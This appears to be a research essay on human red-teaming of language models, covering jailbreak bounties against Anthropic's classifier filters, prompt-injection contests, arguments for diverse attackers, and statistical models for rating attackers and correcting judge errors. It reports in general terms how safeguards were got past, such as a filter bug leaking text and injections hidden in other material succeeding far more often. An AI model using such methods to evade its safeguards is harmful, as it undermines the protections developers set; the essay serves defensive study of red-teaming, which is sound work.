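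Some of the asymmetry may come from the scenarios. Each attack belongs to one scenario, and the 44 come only from scenarios in which someone broke Opus, which may be easier to attack on any model. The Qwen3 attacks come from at least 31 scenarios, including many in which nobody broke Opus. A fairer comparison would use only scenarios in which both models were broken. The paper also doesn't report how many people produced the 44 attacks. The expert view would look very strong if the number were three, but much weaker if it were thirty.

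### The search for a universal jailbreak

Anthropic has run the most demanding public tests of whether anyone can find a universal jailbreak. The target in each was a Claude model behind Constitutional Classifiers, which are language models that filter what the user sends and what the model writes. Anthropic trained these classifiers largely on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

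Anthropic received 800 applications to test the prototype and invited 405 people. A language model graded applicants' written answers for effort, skill and ethics, and Anthropic chose the highest scorers. By their own account, most of those invited had jailbroken models before, and a fair number hunted bounties full time. Anthropic charts the application scores but does not compare them with how people later performed, so the test provides little evidence on whether developers can identify the best attackers in advance.

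Of the 405 people, 183 became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and ran into the filters at least three times. Anthropic estimates that they worked 4,720 hours in total (90% interval about 3,200 to 7,400), or about 26 hours each. They filed 113 reports, 85 of which were usable.

No report met the goal of getting answers to all ten forbidden questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nine reports passed on more than six questions by that standard. When Anthropic required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report passed on more than five, and the best participant passed on six across all of their reports. Many of the better scores were also partly due to how answers were graded. Participants reworded questions until they were almost harmless, or drew out very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected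 points. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in all, mostly for partial results.

One report seemed to describe a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let a little text through after the filter had triggered. It didn't count as a jailbreak of the filters, but the error was a real vulnerability, and the person who found it may have been worth more to the company than most of the people who scored points on the questions.

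The prototype was an unusually hard target because it also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. In February 2025 Anthropic put a more practical version online for a week and invited anyone to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons, in order. The company counts 339 participants, who had more than 300,000 conversations with the system and spent about 3,700 hours in total. Its chart also shows 339 people passing the first question, so the count may leave out those who failed it.

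Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants passed them all on the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline. A two-person team, Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, produced the universal one. The four entrants shared $55,000.

The demonstration and the earlier program used different filters, questions and rules, so we can't safely conclude that an open crowd did better than a selected group, even though the best-of-*n* argument would predict this for a crowd with more spread. Participants in the demonstration could check their answers with an automated grader while working, whereas those in the earlier program mostly got one retry after feedback.

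Later results suggest that such finds have become rare. In January 2026 Anthropic reported on four versions of the defense, which bounty participants had attacked with about 1.7 million queries in total. The participants found 21 attacks, or about one for every 80,000 queries, that got answers with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives on six or more of eight questions. Five of the 21 worked on all eight questions, all against the two older designs. For the newest version, Anthropic counted one serious attack in 198,000 queries and an estimated 1,736 hours of work, and it didn't work on all eight questions.

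The most direct support for the expert view is a footnote in the same paper. Participants had sent 569,000 queries to one of the newer versions without finding a universal jailbreak. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty program then found universal jailbreaks for it, although Anthropic says this took substantial effort and automated tools. A developer relying on the bounty alone would have been overconfident in that version. However, the footnote doesn't report how many experts took part, how long they worked or what they knew about the system, so some of their advantage may have come from better conditions.

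### Skill, or luck, easy targets, copying and hours

A small number of winners doesn't prove that skill is rare. If each of the 339 people in Anthropic's demonstration had the same 1.2% chance of clearing the last level, about four would have cleared it, which is what happened. To tell skill from luck, researchers need to follow the same people over several tasks and preferably analyze the results with a statistical model.

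A contest in September 2025 comes closer to doing this. Over ten days, HackerOne, which runs bounty programs, and Hack The Box, which trains security specialists, set 11 challenges, most of which involved getting a chatbot to reveal protected information. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered, 217 solved at least one challenge and 72 solved all 11. It describes a split between an elite and many players who solved very little. That is a little misleading, because the median player among the 217 solved ten, and the low scorers are mainly the 287 who solved nothing, many of whom may never have tried.

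The final challenge is more informative. It required several steps, and 74 of the 217 players (34%) solved it, whereas 98% solved the easiest one. The counts in Bozdemir and colleagues imply that 123 players solved all ten of the other challenges, and that 72 of these (59%) also solved the final. Only two of the remaining 94 players solved it, or 4% of the 47 who tried. Luck alone would have given the two groups similar rates, so the players must have differed in some lasting way. They all faced the same challenges, so the winners can't have done better by picking easy targets. The difference may still have been motivation, since people who cared more probably worked longer on everything and the contest did not record hours.

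These figures also suggest that the value of the best attackers depends on how hard the target is. Nearly every active player could solve the easiest challenge, a third could solve the hardest, and about 1% of the people in Anthropic's demonstration cleared the last level. The groups and rules differed, so the comparison is rough. But if developers keep making their models more robust, the best attackers will probably matter more relative to average ones.

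An older study is better designed to separate skill from easy targets. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues assigned crowdworkers to models at random and didn't tell them which model they had. They also estimated each worker's effectiveness per attack, so the workers who stood out could not have done so just by submitting more attacks.

It still reflects more than skill. Workers chose their own topics, and some were easier than others. An automated system scored each attack by the AI's most harmful reply, so longer conversations gave workers more chances to get a harmful one. The targets were also far easier to attack than today's, and workers judged about 35% of their own attacks successful. Skill at provoking offensive remarks in 2022 may have little to do with skill at finding a universal jailbreak in 2026.

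Easy targets are harder to rule out in the Gray Swan contest, where participants chose their own models and scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues limited the problem by giving each model a random alias, so people could not choose a target by its reputation. But anyone who tried a few models would soon have noticed which ones were easier to break.

When contest participants reuse their own attacks, as the author of the largest family did, the count of successes makes discovery look more concentrated than it is. Participants can also get credit for attacks they borrowed from others. In the four single-author families, the exact wording didn't spread among participants, though the authors may have adapted something already public. The fifth family, with nine authors, looks more like common knowledge, and Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have arrived at similar attacks because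 they knew the same techniques. A count of distinct techniques per person would help show how concentrated discovery was, but the paper reports only attempts, submissions and successes.

The objection about hours is the most serious, and these data sets don't fully resolve it. In the contest, successes were only as concentrated as attempts. In Anthropic's later tests, the finders of the four universal jailbreaks for the oldest design reported spending an average of 27 hours on each, and the only one for the next design took 100 hours. People in the public demonstration spent an average of about 11 hours, so many of them may have failed because they stopped early.

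How easily automation could replace the top 50 participants depends on whether they were skilled or merely persistent. Persistence is still valuable to a developer that pays only for results, but automated attackers have plenty of it. If that is all the top 50 had, a program could replace them fairly soon. If they had better ideas, or a better sense of which failed attack was worth another try, they would be much harder to replace, and automated tools might make them even better. Gray Swan could test this with its existing records by comparing the 50 busiest participants with everyone else on the same model and scenario after the same number of attempts.

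## The case that a varied group finds what experts and machines miss

Some failures may be visible only to people with a particular language, profession or experience. If so, adding a weak attacker who looks somewhere new can help more than adding another strong one. Experts who know the same tricks and worry about the same harms tend to find the same things. An automated attacker mostly searches where its developers direct it, as when GPT-Red beat people on scenarios that people had written.

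Suppose a model has 40 weaknesses that any expert might notice, and each expert has a 50% chance of finding each one. It also gives bad medical advice in ten ways that only a nurse would recognize as dangerous. Four experts working separately will find 37.5 of the 40 on average, so a fifth adds only 1.25. A nurse with no talent for red-teaming would add more by finding two of the other ten. This assumes that the ten weaknesses exist, that they matter as much as the others, and that the nurse would find some of them.

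### Three kinds of diversity

A group of attackers can vary in who its members are, what techniques they use and what harms they think to look for. Varied techniques help when the developer already knows what it wants to prevent, because a filter that blocks one trick may let another through. Looking for varied harms helps when there are harms the developer hasn't yet identified. A group can have one of these kinds of variety without the other. Ten security specialists might use different tricks to get the same forbidden recipe, while ten schoolteachers might ask plain questions and find problems in ten subjects.

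A red-teamer's background is only a proxy for what they try and what they notice. It often affects both, since a pharmacist knows which drug combinations are dangerous and a migrant worker may know how recruiters cheat people. But people on different continents can learn their jailbreaks from the same online forum, so a developer that recruits by nationality, gender or profession may get a group that looks varied but attacks in much the same way. The languages a person speaks come closest to being more than a proxy, but translation software lets people attack in languages they don't speak, although they may not judge the replies as well as a native speaker would.

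*Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* makes a similar point about research teams. Different concepts of diversity come with different reasons for valuing it, and confusing the concepts leads to unjustified conclusions.

### The Hong-Page theorem and its critics

Lu Hong and Scott Page made the best-known formal argument for choosing diversity over ability in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Their problem solvers are search procedures that look for the point *x*\* where a function *V* is highest. A solver φ that starts at point *x* stops at φ(*x*), which is never worse than *x*. In a group, each solver starts where the last one stopped, until no solver can improve the result.

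The theorem assumes that

- every solver sometimes stops short of *x*\* when working alone
- at every point except *x*\*, at least one solver can move on
- one solver has a better average result than any other
- running the same solver again from its stopping point gains nothing.

Solvers are drawn at random from a pool, with repeats allowed. The theorem is that, with probability one, there are numbers *N*₁ and *N* ≥ *N*₁ for which *N*₁ randomly drawn solvers do better together than the *N*₁ best out of *N*.

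The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked this result in her 2014 paper *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, which illustrates the proof with a die. Each face stands for one of six solvers, and number 1 is the best. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six solvers, who together always reach *x*\* because, until they do, one of them can always move on. Ten thousand throws will include well over a thousand copies of number 1, so the best fifty solvers are all copies of number 1 and do no better than one copy would. The diverse group therefore wins because it contains the best solver and the five others.

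Thompson objects that this does little more than restate the assumptions. It has no bearing on hiring either, since an employer can't take on fifty copies of its best applicant. She also found that the theorem is false as stated and needs the further assumption that no two points have the same value.

Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which doesn't rely on copies. Each solver searched 2,000 points on a circle using three different step lengths between 1 and 20, which gives 6,840 possible solvers. Ten random solvers beat the ten best. Thompson reproduced this result but attributes it to randomness, which often improves algorithms. When she built groups with the highest possible diversity score, they did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

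That test is weaker than it looks, because its score is a poor measure of variety. The score compares two solvers' lists position by position, so it treats 10-6-17 and 17-10-6 as completely different, even though they contain the same three steps. In the example Thompson prints, the random group scores only slightly higher than the best group, 131 to 120 out of a possible 135, although its ten solvers use 19 of the 20 possible step lengths between them and the ten best use only 10. The random group was more varied, but this alone doesn't prove that variety is why it won.

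*Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* gives a similar explanation of the simulation. Varied groups explore in more directions, while top performers tend to resemble one another. The effect depends on a large supply of search methods and a rugged problem, where neighboring points have very different values and a searcher easily gets stuck. On smoother problems, the best performers usually win. The replication in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* found that the models give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. The philosopher Conor Mayo-Wilson defends a modest reading, that picking the best individuals doesn't always produce the best team. This seems right, and it is about the only lesson from the theorem that applies to red-teaming.

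The theorem also describes a different kind of teamwork from most red-teaming. Page writes in *Making the Difference* that problem solving benefits from combining people's tools rather than from holding a portfolio of different people. Red-teamers mostly work separately and the developer pools their findings, which is a portfolio. Variety helps there because the findings overlap less. The Hong-Page mechanism would apply if red-teamers passed on their near misses for others to finish. Even then, the theorem assumes that somebody in the pool can always make progress, and a developer can't know whether that is true.

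The theorem doesn't support inviting everybody either. The political theorist Hélène Landemore used it to argue that including everyone is the easiest way to get varied thinking, an argument that extends naturally to open contests. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) replies that ability is crucial to the Hong-Page results. Earlier research summarized in *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* suggests that diversity matters more for estimating quantities and ability more for hard technical problems. Breaking a well-defended filter looks like a hard technical problem, but noticing an unfamiliar harm fits neither category, so that research doesn't settle who would be better at it.

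Some of the variety could come from machines. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) draw on formal results about groups to argue that developers should stop building and benchmarking generative AI as if each model worked alone. For red-teaming, this suggests running several differently trained automated attackers rather than many copies of the strongest. Such a mix could supply varied techniques, but someone would still have to decide which harms to look for.

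### Outsiders in innovation contests

There is also evidence from people solving real problems. In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) studied 166 scientific problems that researchers at 26 companies had failed to solve. The companies had posted the problems on InnoCentive, a website that offers prizes for solutions. More than 12,000 scientists expressed interest, and Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed those who submitted solutions. People were more likely to win the further they judged the problem to be from their own field. Women also did significantly better than men, which Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute to the different perspectives of people outside the scientific establishment. To illustrate the general idea, they cite a physicist who used electromagnetism to solve what a company had thought was a chemistry problem.

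This doesn't mean a random physicist is better at chemistry than a random chemist. Specialists had already tried these problems, so the usual approaches had probably failed. The outsiders also chose which problems to attempt, and a physicist who enters a chemistry contest probably has an idea for how to solve the problem.

Open red-teaming contests share both features. Participants choose their scenarios, and the developer's staff and automated attackers have often worked on the model first. The lawyer who topped Gray Swan's original platform fits the pattern, but is only one case. But the InnoCentive problems had clear criteria for success, so the study supports variety in techniques and can't show whether outsiders notice harms that nobody has defined.

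### Red-teamers who are targets of the harm

In participatory red-teaming, the people affected by a harm carry out the attacks. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, tried this with 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of Seoul's prestigious universities. Each participant had 45 minutes to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to express this stereotype. They made 82 attempts and rated 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful.

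Participants based their attacks on discrimination they had experienced, heard about or feared, in settings such as job interviews and dating. One used what he had learned as a private tutor about which universities parents prefer. Many of the 139 harmful behaviors they marked across 81 responses were subtle. In the most common type, with 35 cases, the chatbot assumed that regional universities are inferior. In another 27 cases, it described discrimination as a fact of life without criticizing it. An automated judge built to detect insults would probably miss both types.

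The work was also upsetting. Distress and negative mood rose during the session, with effect sizes of about 1, which is large by convention. Participants became more conscious of stigma and thought less of their group, although their individual self-esteem didn't change significantly. Five of the 20 reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support, even though screening had excluded seven applicants at higher risk. Most participants were still willing to do it again, and 14 wanted more time. The strain is also relevant to pay and working conditions.

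The study can't show that experience of the stereotype made people better attackers, because no outsiders attempted the same task. Twenty people from Seoul's top universities might have done as well, especially since Kim and colleagues gave participants general templates to adapt. Participants also judged whether their own attacks succeeded. Those more sensitive to bias recorded more successes (a correlation of 0.49), perhaps because they attacked better or perhaps just because they were quicker to call a response harmful. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a control condition and call for direct comparisons with outsiders.

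One earlier study, *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), did make that comparison. It analyzed 8,360 conversations between 225 red-teamers and a proprietary model. Some assignments were to make the model produce hate speech or stereotypes about people of a particular race or gender. The study assigned half of these attacks to members of the targeted group and half to other people. It also compared the judgments of members and outsiders.

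| Result | Members of the targeted group | Other people | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their attacks broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Their attacks broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| As judges, they said the model broke the rule | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |

Members of the targeted group weren't clearly better at attacking, but they were more likely to recognize harm. Most of that difference came from hate speech, which members judged present in 50% of conversations and outsiders in 41%. So background may matter more for judging responses than for provoking harmful ones. This still affects a red-teamer's value, because an attacker who dismisses a weakness as harmless may never report it to the developer.

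The two attack results are only weak evidence against varied groups. Each red-teamer was told which rule to break and which group to target, so nobody had to think of a harm, which is where experience should help most. All the participants lived in the United States and attacked in English, and Americans probably know many of the common stereotypes about one another. Members and outsiders could also have had equal success rates while finding different failures, and Weidinger and colleagues don't report how much those failures overlapped.

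### How the brief shapes what people find

Weidinger and colleagues also compared the topics of their conversations with those in Ganguli and colleagues' crowdworker study and in a public contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023. Both exercises gave people more open-ended instructions, but the attacks still clustered, so open-ended instructions evidently don't ensure a wide range of attacks. Crowdworkers often asked for help with malicious acts, while contest participants often went after passwords and personal data.

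Ordinary users flagged a fourth set of conversations because the model behaved badly, and about 30% of these fell into a cluster about advice and recommendations. The same cluster contained 0.5% of the crowdworkers' conversations, 0.4% of the contest's and 1.3% of those from Weidinger and colleagues' own, deliberately varied group. Some of the flagged conversations may have been merely unhelpful, and differences in writing style can affect the clustering. But the varied group seems to have largely missed an area where users were having trouble, probably because it had been told to focus on other areas.

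Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, tested how much the brief matters by holding the attacker constant. They first reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, whose instructions ranged from one sentence to more than 500 words. They then had a language model adapt five real briefs written for people to three areas of harm (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of detail, which produced 45 briefs. One automated attacker wrote 100 attacks from each brief. Feffer and colleagues sent these to five targets, for a total of 22,500 attacks, of which about 20,800 gave usable results.

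The area of harm named in the brief mattered nearly as much as the choice of target. A typical change of area shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical change of target by about 1.31. Upward shifts of those sizes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the brief included examples and 14.4% when it didn't. They succeeded 15.1% of the time when the brief defined the harm and 18.7% when it didn't. However, the examples and definitions came with the original five briefs, so other differences between those briefs could explain the gaps. The factor of 1.24 is also rough because it rests on only three areas of harm.

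No people took part, so applying this to human red-teamers is an inference, but a reasonable one, because psychologists have long known that the wording of a problem changes people's decisions. Apparent differences between groups of red-teamers may therefore come from their instructions. If doctors find medical errors and security specialists find data leaks, each group may have been following the developer's instructions. Giving every group the same narrow brief can also hide real differences, as may have happened in Weidinger and colleagues' comparison. A fairer test would randomly assign several briefs within each group, including one that leaves the choice of harm open.

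If the instructions matter this much, a developer may be able to widen its search more cheaply by rewriting them than by recruiting new people. But the developer has to know what to add. A nurse who suggests ten medical dangers for an automated attacker to test could contribute a lot without writing any attacks.

### Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance

Microsoft argues that finding many of the most serious failures requires specialist, multilingual or regional knowledge that no single internal team can fully replicate. It created the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) to draw on outside specialists. EXTRA is the program behind the 18 university gifts and the planned network of specialists.

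The gifts are small and unrestricted. The University of Washington received $25,000 for a lab that studies AI safety and its social side (Pistorius, 2026), and NYU received the same amount for a group that studies the longer-term effects of highly capable AI (NYU, 2026). If all 18 labs received that much, the total would be $450,000, compared with $300,000 in prizes for Gray Swan's latest contest. Microsoft doesn't direct the research, and some of it concerns how AI can help defenders, so the gifts fund a wider range of research but not necessarily more attacks on Microsoft's products.

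The specialist network is more relevant to the case for varied attackers, because its members can take part in red-teaming directly. The announcement contains no results from them. To find out whether they are worth their cost, Microsoft would need to record which of their findings its own team and automated attackers had missed, and whether those findings came from the specialists' knowledge or from a brief that anyone could have followed.

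## Estimating one red-teamer's skill

A developer that wants to invite back its best attackers can usually consult a leaderboard. The person at the top may be skilled, but may also have been lucky, worked longer than everyone else or picked an easy target. The choice of target alone can change a success rate a lot. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest with almost 2,000 participants, some of whom tried to make agents take prohibited actions. These attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time on average when participants put them in the user's message, and 36.8% of the time when they hid them in other material. A participant's choice of route could easily affect their success rate more than their skill did.

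Examiners have the same problem when students sit different exams. They solve it with item response theory, which estimates the students' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

### Skill minus difficulty

The simplest version is the Rasch model. Applied to red-teaming, it gives each attacker *i* a skill θ and each target or scenario *j* a difficulty *b*. If *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, then

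$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_i - b_j .$$

The left side is the log-odds of success. An attacker whose skill equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and each extra unit of skill multiplies the odds by about 2.7. On a hard target, one extra unit of skill raises a 1% chance of success to about 2.7%.

*MathDuels* (2026), a benchmark in which language models solve each other's math problems, points out that this model is mathematically the same as the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies chess ratings. Each attempt is a match between an attacker and a target. Predictions depend only on the difference between skill and difficulty, so adding 10 to every skill and every difficulty changes none of them. The scale therefore needs an anchor, such as setting the average attacker's skill to zero.

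This is also why attackers must share some targets. Suppose a group of chemists attacks only a chatbot and a group of security specialists attacks only a coding agent. We could raise every chemist's skill by one unit, raise the chatbot's difficulty by one unit, and fit the results exactly as well as before, so we couldn't tell from the data which group is better. If some people attack both systems, we can use their results to estimate how much harder one system is than the other, and then compare the two groups.

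We can also compare targets indirectly, so if Ana attacks targets 1 and 2 and Ben attacks targets 2 and 3, we can compare targets 1 and 3. *Inverse Suitability* (2026), which separates the skill of riders from the difficulty of the conditions they ride in, gives the general rule. Suppose we draw a line between each person and each condition that person faced. The model can separate skill from difficulty only if the lines connect every person and condition into one network. But a comparison between two targets is still weak if only two people attacked both, because it depends entirely on how those two happened to do.

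The prompt injection contest that OpenAI used to test GPT-Red seems well linked, because the attacker counts in Dziemian and colleagues imply that each participant tried about four models on average.

A common extension lets some targets separate attackers better than others. It multiplies the gap between skill and difficulty by a discrimination *a*:

$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j(\theta_i - b_j).$$

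The higher *a* is, the more a small difference in skill matters, and when *a* is near zero, skill makes almost no difference. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024) uses this version to compare people and language models on questions meant to be hard for models. The drawback is that it adds a number to estimate for every scenario. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, left discrimination out for this reason when they modeled 17 language models that graded students' answers. Most red-teaming data contain so few successes per scenario that they probably couldn't support an estimate of discrimination either.

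If everyone attempts every task equally often, the Rasch model doesn't change the ranking. *CWE-bench* (2026) fitted it to AI agents that each made four attempts at 250 security tasks, and the estimated abilities were in the same order as the raw scores. The model did put agents and tasks on a common scale, which predicted, for example, that even the strongest agent would fail more often than not on 66 of the tasks. In human contests, attempts are spread much less evenly across tasks, so the model can change the ranking.

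### Two attackers on different targets

Suppose attacker A succeeds in 12 of 100 attempts on a target with an average success rate of 8.5%, and attacker B succeeds in 2 of 100 on a target with an average of 0.5%. These averages are the contest's rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. If an attacker of average skill would match the average on either target, each person's adjusted skill is their own log-odds minus the average log-odds:

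$$\hat\theta_A = \log\tfrac{0.12}{0.88} - \log\tfrac{0.085}{0.915} = 0.38, \qquad \hat\theta_B = \log\tfrac{0.02}{0.98} - \log\tfrac{0.005}{0.995} = 1.40 .$$

A's raw success rate is six times B's, but after the adjustment B is a full unit ahead.

That lead depends on two successes. If 100 people of exactly average skill made 100 attempts each on B's target, about nine of them would succeed at least twice. Statisticians deal with this by shrinkage, which pulls every estimate toward the average, and pulls more when there is less data. It requires an assumption about how much attackers differ, called a prior, which here is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variance of the error in an adjusted skill is roughly 1/(*np*(1 − *p*)), where *n* is the number of attempts and *p* the observed success rate. With this prior, the shrunken estimate is the adjusted skill divided by one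 plus that variance.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes in 100 attempts | 12 | 2 |
| Adjusted skill | 0.38 | 1.40 |
| Error variance | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Skill after shrinkage | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) | 0.29 | 0.58 |

B is still ahead, by 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.65, which gives about an 81% chance that B is the better attacker.

This estimate still slightly overrates B, because a bell curve describes the error poorly with only two successes. Exact binomial probabilities give skills of about 0.32 and 0.73, and a 72% chance that B is better. The result also depends on the prior. If attackers differ half as much as assumed, the 81% falls to about 65%. A developer with enough data can estimate the spread instead of assuming it.

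Very hard targets also measure ordinary attackers inefficiently. The information in a set of attempts is proportional to *np*(1 − *p*), so about 1,560 attempts on the 0.5% target provide as much information about an average attacker as 100 attempts on the 8.5% target. A success on the hard target is impressive, but about 60% of average attackers will have none after 100 attempts, and those attackers can't be ranked against each other.

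### When judges make mistakes

Judges' errors also do more damage when successes are rare. Suppose 1% of attempts on a target truly succeed, and a judge catches 90% of real successes (its sensitivity) but also reports a success in 2% of failures (its false-alarm rate). In 10,000 attempts, the judge catches 90 of the 100 real successes and reports 198 of the 9,900 failures as successes. Only 31% of the 288 recorded successes are real, although the judge is right about 98% of the time.

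One such mistake would erase attacker B's lead. With one real success instead of two, B's skill after shrinkage falls from 0.93 to 0.35, level with A's.

False alarms also hide differences between people. If one attacker truly succeeds 0.5% of the time and another 2%, this judge will record about 2.4% and 3.8%, so a fourfold difference looks like about a 1.5-fold one.

If we know the judge's error rates, we can correct for them. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected recorded rate *r* in terms of the true rate α, the sensitivity *s* and the false-alarm rate *f*, and rearranging their formula gives the true rate:

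$$r = s\alpha + f(1-\alpha), \qquad \alpha = \frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator. In the example, (0.0288 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02) gives the true success rate of 1%. But the estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If the developer believes this rate is 1.5%, the formula gives a true success rate of 1.6%, and at 2.5% it gives 0.4%. People would have to check about 3,000 failures to measure the false-alarm rate to within half a percentage point.

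*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* recommends a simpler correction based on the judge's precision, the share of recorded successes that are real. But precision depends heavily on how common real successes are. The judge in the example has a precision of 31% when 1% of attempts succeed, but about 98% when half of them do. A developer that measures precision on an easy target and applies it to a hard one will barely correct the hard target's recorded success rate.

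Neither correction works well for one person. The formula would give an attacker with one recorded success in 100 attempts a negative success rate. Having people check every recorded success works better, and in the example they would read 288 responses instead of 10,000. This removes most false alarms but doesn't find missed successes. Appeals by contestants help with missed successes but not false alarms, because nobody appeals a verdict in their own favor. In a contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), human judges decided appeals for some of the scenarios.

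### Estimating the truth from several judges

Checking by people assumes that the people are right. When no judge is reliable enough to serve as the standard, a developer can use several and apply a method that A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979. It estimates the true outcomes and the judges' error rates together:

1. Guess the true outcome of each attempt, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and calculate the overall success rate and each judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate.
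3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each attempt succeeded, so that reliable judges count for more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Let π be the overall success rate, and let *v* be 1 if judge *j* reported a success and 0 if not. Step 3 is then

$$P(\text{real}) = \frac{\pi\prod_j s_j^{v_j}(1-s_j)^{1-v_j}}{\pi\prod_j s_j^{v_j}(1-s_j)^{1-v_j} + (1-\pi)\prod_j f_j^{v_j}(1-f_j)^{1-v_j}} .$$

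With one judge of the kind described above, a reported success has a 31% chance of being real. If two such judges err independently and both report a success, the chance rises to 95%. Estimating the judges' error rates from their votes alone requires at least three judges, because two judges' votes don't provide enough information to determine all the unknowns.

The method requires the judges' errors to be independent. If the second judge is a copy of the first, its agreement adds no information and the true chance is still 31%. But the calculation would treat their constant agreement as a sign that both are reliable, and a person who disagreed with them would look unreliable. Different judges can also share a bias. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a simple rule-based judge and a judge built on GPT-4 both often mistook the same safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for a harmful response.

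People also share blind spots. Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure that their crowdworkers knew enough chemistry to tell whether instructions for making a drug or a bomb were any good. If three laypeople are impressed by the same wrong recipe, they will look like good judges because they agree. For contested harms, the majority may be wrong. Weidinger and colleagues found that members of a targeted group recognized more hate speech than outsiders did. If most of the panel were outsiders, the method would count many of the members' extra reports as false alarms.

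Adding more judges of the same kind doesn't fix this. Judges that work differently help, such as a program that checks what an agent actually did. A sample of attempts whose outcomes specialists have established also helps.

### Running the same attack again

Even a perfect judge can only assess the response it sees, and language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same attack may work now and fail a minute later. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, measured this by running each of 384 computer-written attacks 50 times against a simulated application. Many almost never worked, while others worked fairly often. A single try can't reliably distinguish the two groups, because weak attacks sometimes succeed and strong ones sometimes fail.

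Suppose a set of 100 attacks contains 10 that work 60% of the time and 90 that work 2% of the time. Trying each attack once would produce about eight successes, including about two from weak attacks, and would miss about four of the ten strong ones. Running each attack ten times and keeping those that work at least three times would retain nearly all the strong attacks and almost none of the weak ones.

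Freenor and colleagues also showed that the extra information is useful. They had a language model improve the attack generator by studying pairs of similar attacks, one better than the other. The generator improved more when they chose the pairs by success rate over 50 runs than by the result of a single run.

Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack in their benchmark only once per model because there were so many, and they acknowledge that the results may be unreliable. A developer ranking red-teamers could save money by rerunning only the attacks that worked the first time. This would help distinguish reliable attacks from lucky ones, but it would miss strong attacks that failed on their only try.

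Reruns can also reduce errors by the judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several judged successes for each harmful goal before concluding that the model is broken. This works best when the judge's errors are random. If the judge always mistakes a harmless style of response for a harmful one, reruns may only repeat the false alarm.

We learn a lot about an attack by rerunning it fifty times, but very little about whether its author can write another, so the reruns don't count as fifty attempts by that person.

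### Where the assumptions fail

The Rasch model assumes that attempts are independent and that the probability of success depends only on skill and difficulty. Real red-teamers violate these assumptions in several ways.

The most damaging problem for the worked example is that one person's attempts resemble each other. Suppose each attacker's 100 attempts were ten variations on each of ten ideas, and results within an idea had a correlation of 0.5. The 100 attempts would then provide only as much information as 18 independent ones. Redoing the calculation for A and B on that basis lowers the chance that B is better from 81% to about 54%, hardly better than a guess. Cong and colleagues had a similar problem because many of the answers in their data responded to the same question. They added a term for how well each grader did on each question, and an analyst could do the same for each attacker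 and idea after deciding which attempts share an idea.

Participants also improve with practice, so if most of them start with the easy scenarios, the later scenarios will look easier than they are. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) describes an online game in which players trick a language model into revealing passwords. The levels generally get harder, but the game presents some of them in random order, which lets researchers separate the effect of practice from that of difficulty on those levels.

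Another problem is that people stop when they succeed. A Gandalf session ends when the player enters the right password or gives up. If every player has a 10% chance per attempt and keeps going until they succeed, the average of their individual success rates will be about 26%, because anyone who succeeds on the first attempt scores 100%. Pooling all the attempts gives roughly the correct 10%. A Rasch model fitted to every attempt can account for stopping, as long as the decision to stop depends only on recorded results. But it will overestimate the skill of someone who quits because they have run out of ideas, since their later attempts would mostly have failed.

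Contestants also choose their targets, but the adjustment for A and B assumed that equally able people had attacked both. If the people who attacked the hard target were one unit more skilled on average, B's adjusted skill would be 2.40, not 1.40. Shared targets help correct for this, except when people seek out targets on which their favorite tricks work, because then each person's results come from the targets that suit them best.

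The contest offers a partial solution to this problem. Its website preselected one of the disguised models for each participant, effectively at random. Comparing people only on that first model would be close to a randomized test, though many participants may have switched away quickly.

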